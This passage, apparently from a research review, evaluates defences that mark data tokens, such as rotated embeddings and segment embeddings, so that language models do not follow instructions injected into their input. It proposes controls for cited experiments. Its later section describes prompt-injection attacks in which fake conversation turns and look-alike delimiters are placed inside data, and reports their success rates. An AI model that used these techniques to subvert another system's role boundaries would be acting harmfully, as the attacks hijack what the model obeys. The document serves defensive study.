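To find out whether a model uses the mark, researchers have to change it. In 1,000 prompts with an unrelated instruction in the data, Zverev and colleagues replaced the rotated vectors for that instruction's words with unrotated ones. They kept the wording, position and delimiters the same. The model then carried out the instruction almost twice as often.

This is the best evidence that a mark on the input affects which text a model obeys. However, the edited words were the only unrotated ones in a rotated passage, so they may have stood out for that reason alone. A useful control would be to remove the rotation from a harmless phrase nearby instead. If the model still obeyed the inserted instruction more often, the break in rotation would explain part of the effect. Researchers could also rotate a genuine instruction and check whether the model stops following it.

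The model might also learn to undo the mark in its first few layers, since this would let it reuse what it learned before fine-tuning. To check, Zverev and colleagues compared the activations of marked and standard models at the last token of the prompt. With rotation, the cosine similarity started near 0, rose to about 0.8 at layer 8 and ended around 0.7. With segment embeddings, it exceeded 0.9 at layer 9. They conclude that the models do not unlearn the rotation and that rotation has a stronger effect than segment embeddings.

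The comparison lacks a baseline, because two standard models trained separately would also differ somewhat. A more direct test would swap the mark at each layer in turn by copying activations from a version of the prompt with the other mark. If the swap stopped affecting the reply after the first few layers, the model would have finished using the mark by then, even if a probe could still detect it.

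### Fake turns inside marked text

An attacker cannot remove a data label by writing a look-alike delimiter, because the look-alike is itself labeled as data. Zverev and colleagues say that fixed labels therefore prevent delimiters in outside text from changing its role. The label does stay the same, but the model may still treat the look-alike as a real delimiter.

Edelman and colleagues remark that studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams report better resistance to injection but don't test forged special tokens, which this report calls look-alike delimiters. They do not mention rotation. However, Wu and colleagues did test something similar. One of their attacks ends the data with a fake reply and a fake new request, labelled with ordinary role words. After training without attacks, Llama-2-13B resisted this 7% of the time with special delimiters and 40% with segment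 embeddings. The fake turn therefore still worked 60% of the time with segment embeddings, even though every data token was marked correctly.

Rotation had mixed results on the same type of attack. The fake turns copied the plain-word headings of the model's own template, without its special tokens. When the attack text appeared at both ends of the data, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 16% of attacks with rotation and 15% without it. Mistral 7B resisted 76% with rotation, while the standard version resisted 98%.

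Look-alike delimiters need to be tested separately from fake turns in plain words, since the two had quite different success rates in the tests by Zhan's group. A direct test would put look-alikes in text with the correct mark, then repeat the attack, changing only the mark. If the success rate hardly changed, the model would be taking the role from the look-alike even when every token carries the correct mark.
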